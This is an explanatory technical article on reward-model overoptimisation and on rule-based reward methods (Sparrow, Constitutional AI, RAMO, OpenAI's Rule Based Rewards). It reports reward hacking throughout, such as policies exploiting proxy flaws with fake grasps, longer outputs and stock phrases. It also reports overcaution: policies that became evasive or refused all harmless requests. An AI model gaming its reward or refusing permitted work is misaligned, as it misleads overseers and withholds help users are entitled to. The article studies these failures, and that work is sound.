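These experiments treat the labels as correct by definition, so they can't detect a gap between what human labellers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The labels rewarded the appearance of grasping, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have taught the wrong behaviour.

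The gold model is also perfectly consistent, unlike human labellers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made a similar setup more realistic by reversing 25% of the labels at random. Random reversals imitate carelessness quite well, but real labellers often disagree in systematic ways because they want different things.

The gold model is itself a reward model trained on human comparisons. If it shares a mistake with the proxies, such as favouring long answers, a policy that exploits the mistake will appear to have improved. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this. Evaluations with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies showed less reward hacking than evaluations with a general language model not trained on that data. Gold-model experiments are therefore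 better evidence for the shape of the curve than for how much optimisation is safe with human labels.

### Three outputs and one bad incentive

In an example adapted from Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a model can give only three outputs, A, B and C, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model produces A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time.

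The proxy reward gives 60% weight to true value and 40% to an irrelevant feature on which C scores highly. Its value is 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so C, the worst output, has the highest, slightly above A's. Solving the KL-penalised objective exactly gives the optimal policy for each β.

| KL penalty β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
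|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from B to A, because the proxy correctly scores A well above B. The proxy gap between A and C is only 0.02, so it has little effect until β falls to a similar size. The true value peaks at 0.86 when β is about 0.035. Below that, B has almost disappeared, and the proxy reward can rise further only by replacing A with C. C becomes more likely than A at a β of about 0.006, and the true value falls to 0.4 as β approaches zero.

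In the last step in the table, the proxy reward rises by less than 0.01 while the true value falls by 0.23. A developer watching only the proxy reward would see the run levelling off, but not the fall in true value.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

The proxy in this example would pass an ordinary accuracy test with a score of 92%, which is higher than many real reward models achieve. When the reference model generates two different outputs, they are A and B 92% of the time, and the proxy ranks that pair correctly. It ranks every pair containing C wrongly, but those pairs are rare.

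Fluri, Lang and colleagues state the general point in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best available. As with the robot arm that learned to spin, regret depends on what the optimised policy does rather than on the average training example.

Making the bad output rarer doesn't help much. Suppose C appears once in a million responses and so contributes practically nothing to the training error. With β = 0.1, the policy still produces C more often than A if the proxy scores C at least 1.31 higher. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of C's rarity, so the proxy's error must be larger for the policy to favour a rare output than a common one, but not enormously larger.

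Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by optimising a proxy. The loss arises because the proxy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(error/β), up to rescaling, compared with the policy that the true reward would have produced. The error is the proxy reward minus the true one, and because of the rescaling, only differences between errors matter. In the three-output example, the proxy's error is 0.52 higher for C than for A, which multiplies the odds of C against A by about 180 at β = 0.1 and by more than 10²² at β = 0.01.

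More data of the same kind may not solve the problem either. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons, it will make some errors, and training concentrates them on responses the starting policy rarely produces. Once the policy has changed, it would be better to have the errors elsewhere, but the reward model is still the best fit to the old responses.

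Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar test accuracy can rank outputs differently. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given the same 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds scored different ones highest more than half the time. Their disagreement also grew as a policy was optimised against one of them.

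### Ensembles

If reward models disagree about unusual responses, one remedy is to ask several of them. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the last subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined reward = mean − c · variance,

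where c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four models score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and with c = 0.5 the penalised score is 0. A response that all five models score at 1.5 keeps that score under every method. The mean prefers the first response, even though only one model likes it, while both cautious methods prefer the second.

With best-of-n, the cautious methods showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, even with a quarter of the labels reversed. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three ensemble methods improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty of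 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarisation with their largest reward models, the summaries beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with a shared pretrained model and 85.3% with a single reward model. Separate pretraining evidently makes the errors more varied, but it takes a lot of compute, and here five pretraining runs raised the win rate by less than five percentage points over a single reward model.

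The ensembles also failed whenever all their members made the same error. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, but when it was for factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer places for errors. In each case every member gave the changed outputs higher rewards, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

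A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains both results. As more reward models are averaged, the resulting policy approaches the one that the average over infinitely many such models would produce. Independent errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share. In the three-output example, adding more reward models would not help if they all overrated C for the same reason.

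Coste and colleagues may have seen better results partly because their gold model was also a reward model, so any preferences it shared with the ensemble would have counted as true quality.

### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

The most direct response to distribution shift is to have people label the policy's new outputs. Ackermann and colleagues wanted to avoid that cost, so they refit the reward model to the old comparisons but give more weight to the ones that resemble what the policy now writes. The weight of a pair is

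w = [π(chosen) · π(rejected)] / [π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the one that wrote the pairs. In the three-output example at β = 0.005, a comparison of A with C gets a weight of about 22, while one of A with B gets almost none. The refitted model would then concentrate on the comparison that the original proxy got wrong. This works only if the old data contain some pairs with C, however. If the starting policy never wrote a response of that kind, there is nothing to reweight.

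The full method alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model, and after each round it measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested it with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, three rounds of policy training gave a win rate of 73.6% against reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four percentage points.

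It is less clear that the reweighting accounts for most of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on the summarisation task, with one run each.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value model reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

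Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model throughout, produced about two thirds of the improvement. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

The weights used in practice were also close to 1. Small changes in probability multiply over a long text, so the raw weights vary wildly and a few pairs could dominate the training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 22 into 1.003 and a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. The refitted model probably improves on the original, but its correction is far from the one derived in theory.

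They also compared their method with one that does use the policy's new outputs but labels them automatically. On summarisation with the smallest policy, this second method averaged 57.1%, below ordinary PPO, and its results varied widely between runs. New outputs are of limited use without reliable labels, and the experiments did not test having the gold model label them.

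## Written rules as labelling instructions: Sparrow, Constitutional AI and RAMO

A company that wants its chatbot to be polite, lawful and honest has no gold model to label its data. At best it has a list of rules in ordinary language. DeepMind had people apply its rules to each response, while Anthropic used a language model. A university team later added a small model that chooses which rules the labelling model should apply.

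### Sparrow: one judgement per rule

DeepMind presented its chatbot Sparrow in *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). It wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as a ban on threatening statements, and collected two kinds of labels. For the first, people compared candidate answers and picked the better one, as in ordinary RLHF. If an answer made a factual claim, they also saw the source Sparrow had found to support it. For the second, each participant received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had.

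A preference model was trained on the comparisons, and a second reward model was trained on the rule judgements. The second model takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates whether the response breaks that rule, so one network covers all 23 rules. The policy was then trained by reinforcement learning on a combination of the two models' scores.

Labellers have less discretion when they are asked about one rule at a time. If they are asked which answer is less harmful, each labeller can decide how to weigh rudeness against bad medical advice. Whether an answer contains a threat is a much narrower question. People who try to provoke violations also elicit bad responses that rarely appear in ordinary conversations, and a reward model is most likely to be wrong about those responses.

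Participants got Sparrow to break a rule 8% of the time. SiliconANGLE (2022) quotes DeepMind as saying that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which would be about a quarter of the time. Both rates come from deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Human judgements also supplied both the training labels and the test results, so both would miss the kinds of violation that people tend to overlook.

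### Constitutional AI: a model as the labeller

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used no human labels for harmlessness. They started from a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. It repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

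The resulting model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both responses and one principle, again drawn at random, from another set of 16. Under one of these principles, the better response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model chose between the responses by answering (A) or (B).

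This produced 182,831 comparisons, one per prompt. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. Anthropic added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single preference model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Soft labels from the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the feedback model's answer contains more than a choice. Suppose it gives (A) a probability of 0.45 and (B) 0.15, with the rest going to other tokens. Rescaling the two so that they add up to one gives A a label of q = 0.75. The preference model then minimises

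loss = −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d),

where d is A's score minus B's. The minimum is at d = log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.10 here.

Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They attribute this to the feedback model's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 75% probability are right about three quarters of the time.

Constitutional AI also had the feedback model reason step by step before answering. This made it more accurate, but the model usually stated its choice in the reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on such labels drifted towards extreme responses. Limiting the labels to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more.

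With the tighter limit, no pair can push its two scores more than log 1.5, or 0.41, apart, whereas a label of 0.99 pushes them towards a gap of 4.6. Nearly every label must also have ended up at 0.4 or 0.6, so these soft labels no longer distinguished clear cases from close ones.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and evasive answers

Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with two models at once and choose between their answers to each message. It used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. At any given level of helpfulness, policies trained on AI labels were more harmless than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding step-by-step reasoning made the policies trained on AI labels slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

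The two sets of labellers had followed different instructions, so this result doesn't by itself show that AI labels are better than human ones. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless response, and few responses are more harmless than a flat "I can't answer that". The policy trained on those labels became evasive, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. For the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Workers therefore marked the older policy down for the evasiveness it had learned from its labels.

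The harmlessness rating of the human-labelled policy fell in the later stages of training, probably because the policy was becoming more evasive. But the same policy became steadily less harmful when measured with a model that predicts how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4.

So the experiment shows that AI labels make a rule easier to change, but not that a model applies a given rule better than people do. Anthropic would have needed tens of thousands of new human judgements to remove the preference for evasive answers. With AI labels, it could rewrite the principles and run the feedback model again.

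The new policies were almost never evasive, but with too much training they became harsh towards users or answered most provocative prompts with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues recognise this as overoptimisation. A kind phrase may well make one response better than another, but a preference model that has learned this will reward the phrase everywhere. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help, although they judged this only by reading samples.

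### RAMO: choosing the rules on which responses differ

A random draw from 16 principles, many of them general and similar, usually picks one that applies, but a draw from a hundred specific rules often won't. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, compare random selection to a judge applying traffic law in a cybercrime case. Their reward model, RAMO, learns from labels based on the five rules that best distinguish the two responses in each pair.

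They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, then read a response and a rule and answered "Yes", "No" or "Irrelevant" to whether the response follows the rule. The rating is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", so it runs from −1 to 1 and stays near zero when the rule doesn't apply. Each rule received the selection score

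|rating of A − rating of B| + γ · similarity(prompt, rule),

where the similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts and γ is 2. The five rules with the highest scores are the critical ones for that pair.

Finding the five critical rules this way takes 200 ratings per pair. Li and colleagues therefore trained a 3B model, the Rule Adapter, on about 63,000 fully rated pairs to predict the five rules from the prompt and the two responses. For a new pair, the Rule Adapter predicts five rules, the 70B model rates both responses on each, and the response with the higher average is labelled as chosen. They labelled 1,000 pairs this way and used them to fine-tune Skywork, an existing 8B reward model.

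### The information argument

Li and colleagues justify the choice of rules with a theorem. Let H be the true preference, with A and B equally likely to be better, and let each rule cast a vote T. If d is the gap between the rule's two ratings, the proof assumes that the vote is right with probability σ(d). The mutual information between T and H, which is how much the vote reduces uncertainty about the truth, is then

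I(T; H) = log 2 − h(σ(d)), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

A gap of zero gives no information, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.04 bits, a gap of 1 gives 0.16 bits, and a gap of 2, the largest possible, gives 0.47 bits. If the votes are also independent of one another once the truth is known, the five most informative rules are the five with the largest gaps.

One step in the proof is wrong, but the theorem still holds. The step adds up the information from separate rules, which would mean that three rules with gaps of 2 supply 1.4 bits about a question whose answer contains only one bit. The theorem needs only the weaker fact that replacing a rule with a more reliable one never lowers the total information.

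The proof's assumptions are a bigger problem. A large gap shows that a rule separates the two responses, but the proof assumes it also shows which response is better. One of the paper's examples suggests otherwise. A user asks the model to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character in the sitcom *Friends*. One response is friendly and the other is sarcastic. The friendly response wins because the largest gaps are on rules against rudeness, against judgmental language and in favour of a polite tone. Li and colleagues find this selection intuitive, even though the user asked for a sarcastic character.

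It is also doubtful that the selected rules are independent. In another example, two responses outline a social media handbook for the armed forces, and only one mentions privacy. Three of the five selected rules are about privacy and a fourth is about cybersecurity. If only one response mentions a topic, the two responses differ widely on every rule about it, so the method tends to pick near-duplicates and count one consideration several times.

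The theorem also omits the similarity term, which seems to have mattered a good deal. When γ was 0.1 and the gaps decided almost everything, the reward model scored 93.4% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench, about the same as the 93.3% it scored with labels from five randomly drawn rules. The score was 94.9% at γ = 2 and 92.6% at γ = 10.

### What the reward model and the policy gained

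RAMO's final safety score on RewardBench was 95.1%, up from 92.7% for the Skywork model it started from. This was the highest safety score on the leaderboard in January 2025, ahead of far larger models, and *RuleAdapter* (Li et al., 2025), the conference version of the paper, reported the same ranking in May. The benchmark has 740 safety comparisons, so its published percentages can be converted into numbers of pairs.

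| Type of prompt | Pairs | Skywork | RAMO | Change in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that models should not answer | 136 | 77.2% | 91.2% | +19 |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 95.0% | 98.0% | +3 |
| Requests for offensive content | 100 | 98.0% | 99.0% | +1 |
| Other prompts that models should refuse | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | +3 |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 250 | 96.4% | 93.2% | −8 |
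| All | 740 | 92.7% | 95.1% | +18 |

RAMO got better at preferring refusals and worse at identifying unnecessary ones. The same shift appeared with two other starting models. It also grew with training, with accuracy on the harmless prompts falling from 94.0% after one pass over the data to 90.0% after four. The rule pool may be part of the reason, since most of its 100 rules require caution or good values and only a handful require usefulness, so a refusal breaks few of them.

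Li and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from simpler methods. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9%, and having GPT-4 label the pairs without rules gave 93.4%. RAMO's lead over the 100-rule version is about nine comparisons. Li and colleagues chose the number of rules, γ and the training settings on this same benchmark, and using three or ten rules scored lower, at 93.9%. The Rule Adapter clearly saves computation, but the evidence that it produces better labels is weak.

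Finally, they used RAMO as the reward in PPO, with 12,000 prompts. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, a 1-billion-parameter model improved from 54.2% to 56.8% and a 3-billion-parameter model from 76.7% to 77.4%. They didn't run PPO with another reward model for comparison, so any decent safety reward might have worked as well. The reward model's errors would also encourage the policies to refuse harmless requests, which a multiple-choice test can't detect.

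### What gets lost between the rule and the score

Sparrow's rule model takes the rule as an input, so a developer can use it to estimate which rule a response has broken. Constitutional AI and RAMO discard the rule once it has been used to produce a label. Anthropic's preference model is trained on pairs of responses, each with a number, so it has to learn an average over 16 principles. If one principle favours a response at 0.9 and another at 0.3, the best prediction it can make is 0.6, and nobody can tell from that score that the principles conflicted.

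RAMO also discards the strength of the preference. It averages ratings on a continuous scale but keeps only which response was preferred, although the same ratings could have supplied a soft label with no extra work.

Soft labels also make irrelevant rules less damaging. If a principle has no bearing on a conversation, a well-calibrated feedback model should give a probability close to 50%, and such a label has little effect on the preference model. A hard label records the same uncertainty as a definite preference, so choosing relevant rules matters more for RAMO than it did for Constitutional AI. Randomly drawn principles still sometimes fit the conversation badly. In Anthropic's self-criticism example about shoplifting, the model's critique was that its answer might be too intense for young children, though the user hadn't mentioned any.

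Vague rules cause different errors in human and model labelling. Human labellers may disagree about what counts as insulting, but some of that disagreement cancels out across many of them. A single model that treats "polite" as "never sarcastic" will do so in every comparison, so its error doesn't cancel out.

The training data covers cases unevenly in all three systems. Sparrow's rule model was trained on few violations of the rules that participants found hard to break. Anthropic's feedback model compared responses only on prompts meant to provoke harm, so its labels don't cover harmless questions that sound dangerous.

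### Since 2022

The 2022 evidence on AI labellers is out of date because models have since become stronger. Bai and colleagues tested their models on 438 comparisons and found that only the largest, with step-by-step reasoning, came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. By early 2025, Li and colleagues had replaced the human labels in Anthropic's published comparisons with labels from their openly available 70B model, using five selected rules. A reward model trained on 5,000 of the relabelled pairs scored 93.7% on safety, against 91.2% with the human labels. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the model trained on human labels scored higher, at 94.0% against 89.6%.

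Developers have also questioned whether rules should be turned into preference labels at all. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) argues that any change in safety policy can require costly relabelling, and describes a system in which a language model grades responses against rules during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has used this approach since GPT-4, according to The Decoder. Others write separate criteria for each prompt instead of choosing from a fixed pool.

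## Written rules added to a learned reward: OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

In one of OpenAI's experiments, annotators ranked answers to messages about self-harm, and some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number. That number doesn't help users in other countries, and fixing a problem like this often means collecting the labels again.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes OpenAI's alternative, which keeps the safety rules out of the preference data. The reward model learns only which answers are more helpful, from conversations that contain no unsafe requests. On safety-related prompts, a language model grades each answer against the rules, and the system adds a weighted sum of those grades to the helpfulness score.

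### From a safety policy to yes-or-no questions

The example policy in OpenAI's experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns every request to one of three response types. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for messages about self-harm, also acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help. The model should comply with all other requests, including those on sensitive subjects, such as a request to classify a piece of hateful text.

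OpenAI broke these descriptions down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology and that it insults the user. The same proposition can count for or against a response. For example, a full answer is the aim when the model should comply but unacceptable when it should refuse.

The grader judges one point at a time, as Sparrow's human raters did, because OpenAI found that language models are more accurate at this than at rating a response against a whole policy.

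The grader reads the conversation, one proposition and a few worked examples, then answers yes or no. Its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature, φ. Five more features estimate how likely the response is to fall into each of five quality classes, from "ideal" down to "contains disallowed content". To compute them, the system multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescales the five products so that they add up to one. The total reward is

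R(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_N φ_N(x, y),

where R_helpful is the reward model's score and each w is a weight. N is 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

The researchers marked propositions as true or false for only 518 responses and used the labels to revise the grader's prompts by hand.

### Fitting the weights

The weights come from synthetic comparisons. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of known quality. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, for example, it wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the disallowed content. The policy already implies how these four should rank, so nobody had to label them. For each pair with a better and a worse response, the fitting procedure minimises a hinge loss:

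loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)).

The loss is zero once the better response's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse one's, so unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it then stops widening the gap. Because the loss uses the total reward, the fitted weights also suit the scale of the particular reward model.

Suppose a user asks for malware and the reward uses only three propositions. The weights are 2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −3 for disallowed content. All the numbers in this example are invented.

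| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Abrupt change of subject | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Working malware | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −1.30 |

The polite refusal, for instance, scores 0.4 + 2 × 0.98 − 1.5 × 0.02 − 3 × 0.01 = 2.30. The helpfulness score alone would rank the malware first. With the rules added, the polite refusal scores more than 1 above every other response and the malware more than 1 below every other, so the loss is zero. If the weight on judgmental language were −1, the polite refusal would score only 0.84 above the scolding one. The loss on that pair would be 0.16, and gradient descent would make the weight more negative.

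With so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type would have been enough. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules should be no stronger than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities like writing style.

Ranking the synthetic responses correctly doesn't determine how cautious the policy should be. OpenAI also tried setting the weights by hand, from 10 for an ideal response to −10 for disallowed content. In a medium-sized policy, these weights raised the share of safe responses from 94.5% to 98.6% but lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 93.7% to 87.7%. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers might reasonably prefer the hand-set weights.

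### How good the grader has to be

OpenAI tested graders of four sizes. For each size, the table gives the grader's accuracy on the propositions and the total reward's ranking errors, meaning comparisons where a worse response scored above the ideal one.

| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, soft refusals | Ranking errors, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
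| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader was wrong about more than half of the propositions, yet the total reward ranked hard refusals fairly well. Fitting the weights can compensate for a biased grader. If the grader outputs "yes" too often, its probability of "yes" may still be somewhat higher when the proposition is true, and a linear function can use that difference.

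The ranking errors are probably lower than they would be on a policy's own responses, because the test partly used examples the rule grader had already got right. The language model wrote each synthetic response to show particular traits, and the system kept only the responses in which the grader and other filters confirmed those traits.

Weak graders made most of their ranking errors on requests that the model should answer. As a result, policies trained with smaller graders refused more requests unnecessarily, while their safety stayed about the same.

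### Safer than no safety data, less safe than human labels

OpenAI used PPO to train three policies, each about as large as GPT-4, and compared them. The first used only helpfulness data. For the second, experienced annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and OpenAI added the resulting comparisons to the reward model's training data. The third used Rule Based Rewards.

Researchers on the team then judged the responses without knowing which policy had written them. OpenAI also ran automated tests on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The tests included another 198 prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

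| Training | Safe, human evaluation | Not over-refusing, human evaluation | Safe, WildChat | Not over-refusing, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The policy trained on human safety data even refused to discuss strategies for stealing a base in baseball. It refused unnecessarily much more often in the human evaluation than on XSTest, although the human evaluation included the XSTest prompts. Most of the unnecessary refusals in the human evaluation were therefore probably responses to WildChat prompts that a moderation model had flagged but the evaluators considered harmless.

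OpenAI's main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the rate of safe responses and the rate of not over-refusing in the human evaluation. The policy trained with Rule Based Rewards scored 97.1, the one trained with human safety data 91.7, and the one trained on helpfulness data alone 95.8. The policy with no safety data beat the one with human safety labels, which is a good reason not to rely on F1. F1 gives refusing to discuss baseball the same weight as providing instructions for a crime.

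The safe rates in the human evaluation are also a limited measure of safety, because even a policy without safety training rarely gives a dangerous answer to a harmless prompt. The evaluators classed 283 of the prompts as harmless and only 70 as calling for a hard refusal. The published percentages correspond to 21, 0 and 9 unsafe answers out of 330, in the order of the table. WildChat is a better test of safety because every prompt in the sample was flagged as unsafe. On those prompts, 4.0% of responses were unsafe after training with Rule Based Rewards, compared with 0.2% after training with human safety data.

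The WildChat and XSTest figures in the table are based on the same propositions used in training. OpenAI tested on new prompts and replaced the fitted weights with simple cut-offs, but a response that fools the grader in training could still fool it in the test. But the overlap doesn't seem to explain the results. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated 95.2% of the WildChat responses from the Rule Based Rewards policy as safe, compared with 98.8% for the policy trained on human safety data.

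Rule Based Rewards also helped correct reward models that were already too cautious. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety data cut unnecessary refusals by 16 percentage points in medium-sized policies. Adding them to one trained on outdated safety labels cut refusals by 10 points and made the policy slightly safer, without any new human comparisons. The second result is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's claim that the method makes a changed safety policy easier to apply.

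### The policy that refused everything

The policy in the comparison came from OpenAI's second attempt at training on human safety data. The first attempt produced a policy that got a perfect safety score by refusing too much, including every harmless request in the test set.

The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers because its training data contained three times as many high-ranked refusals as low-ranked ones. OpenAI had told annotators to collect varied responses, but not how often to include a refusal when the prompt was harmless. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a low-ranked refusal, while the unsafe prompts supplied plenty of high-ranked ones. The imbalance had this effect even though safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

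OpenAI discovered the problem only after training the policy. It then corrected the data by replacing one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

Rule Based Rewards avoid this failure. If the policy refuses a harmless request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the reward falls, even if no dataset included a similar one. The grader scores the policy's current responses, whereas a reward model has to generalise from responses that other models wrote earlier. OpenAI therefore argues for skipping distillation, the step in which a reward model learns the rules from labelled examples.

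The episode shows that distillation can go badly wrong, but it's weaker evidence that distillation is a bad idea, because the written instructions were incomplete and a better balance of examples largely fixed the problem. The fitted weights also come from comparisons, but OpenAI deliberately balanced those comparisons, and a linear function with about 20 weights has little capacity to learn anything strange.

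The paper does not test a reward model trained on the same synthetic rankings. The human-data policy differs from the Rule Based Rewards policy in who labelled the responses, how the responses were produced and whether the rules were distilled into a reward model, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of distillation. OpenAI also trained a version with the human data cut to 518 responses, which did slightly worse than the main policies, but this tests how much labelling each method needs rather than the effect of distillation.

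Distillation can also keep the rules. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at NVIDIA that takes a principle as an input, as Sparrow's rule model did, and predicts whether a response satisfies it. They used a language model to extract yes-or-no principles, such as whether code is readable, from human-written feedback, and kept only those the annotators agreed on. This left 1,414 distinct principles, compared with OpenAI's 21 propositions. These models can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on a matching amount of data, and a developer can change the principle without retraining. However, Wang and colleagues tested mainly for correctness and general quality, so it is unclear whether the approach would work as well for a detailed refusal policy.

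### What direct grading costs

A reward model scores a response in one pass. Rule Based Rewards also require a grader model to judge 13 to 18 propositions about the response, and the main experiments used a grader about the size of GPT-4. OpenAI doesn't report how much compute this adds.

Grading also depends on assigning each prompt the right response type. OpenAI assigned the types automatically, and human labels matched the automatic ones for 90% of the prompts marked for a hard refusal and 85% of those marked for compliance. When the type is wrong, even accurate grading pushes the policy in the wrong direction, as when a dangerous prompt is marked for compliance and the reward penalises a refusal. For the policy trained on human safety data, people labelled the response types, which may be one reason it was safer on WildChat.

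The grader's errors carry over into the reward. Even the largest grader was only 83% accurate on whether a response fully complies, although it reached 97% on disallowed content. Both figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the same 518 responses that the researchers used to revise the grading prompts. Researchers can correct a mistake in a grading prompt for all the data at once, whereas a mistake in the instructions to annotators can mean discarding labels.

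The method needs a policy that people can break down into clear statements. OpenAI expects it to be harder to use for tasks like judging essays, where a rule can forbid slang but can't easily define a coherent argument. OpenAI also warns that replacing human judgements with a model's reduces human oversight and can amplify the model's biases.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Rule Based Rewards decide from the prompt whether the model should refuse. That works badly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as a question about igniting fireworks. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions, which OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents as a further step after Rule Based Rewards. The reward judges the response itself:

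reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. An explanation of why the model can't help, with useful alternatives, also counts as helpful.

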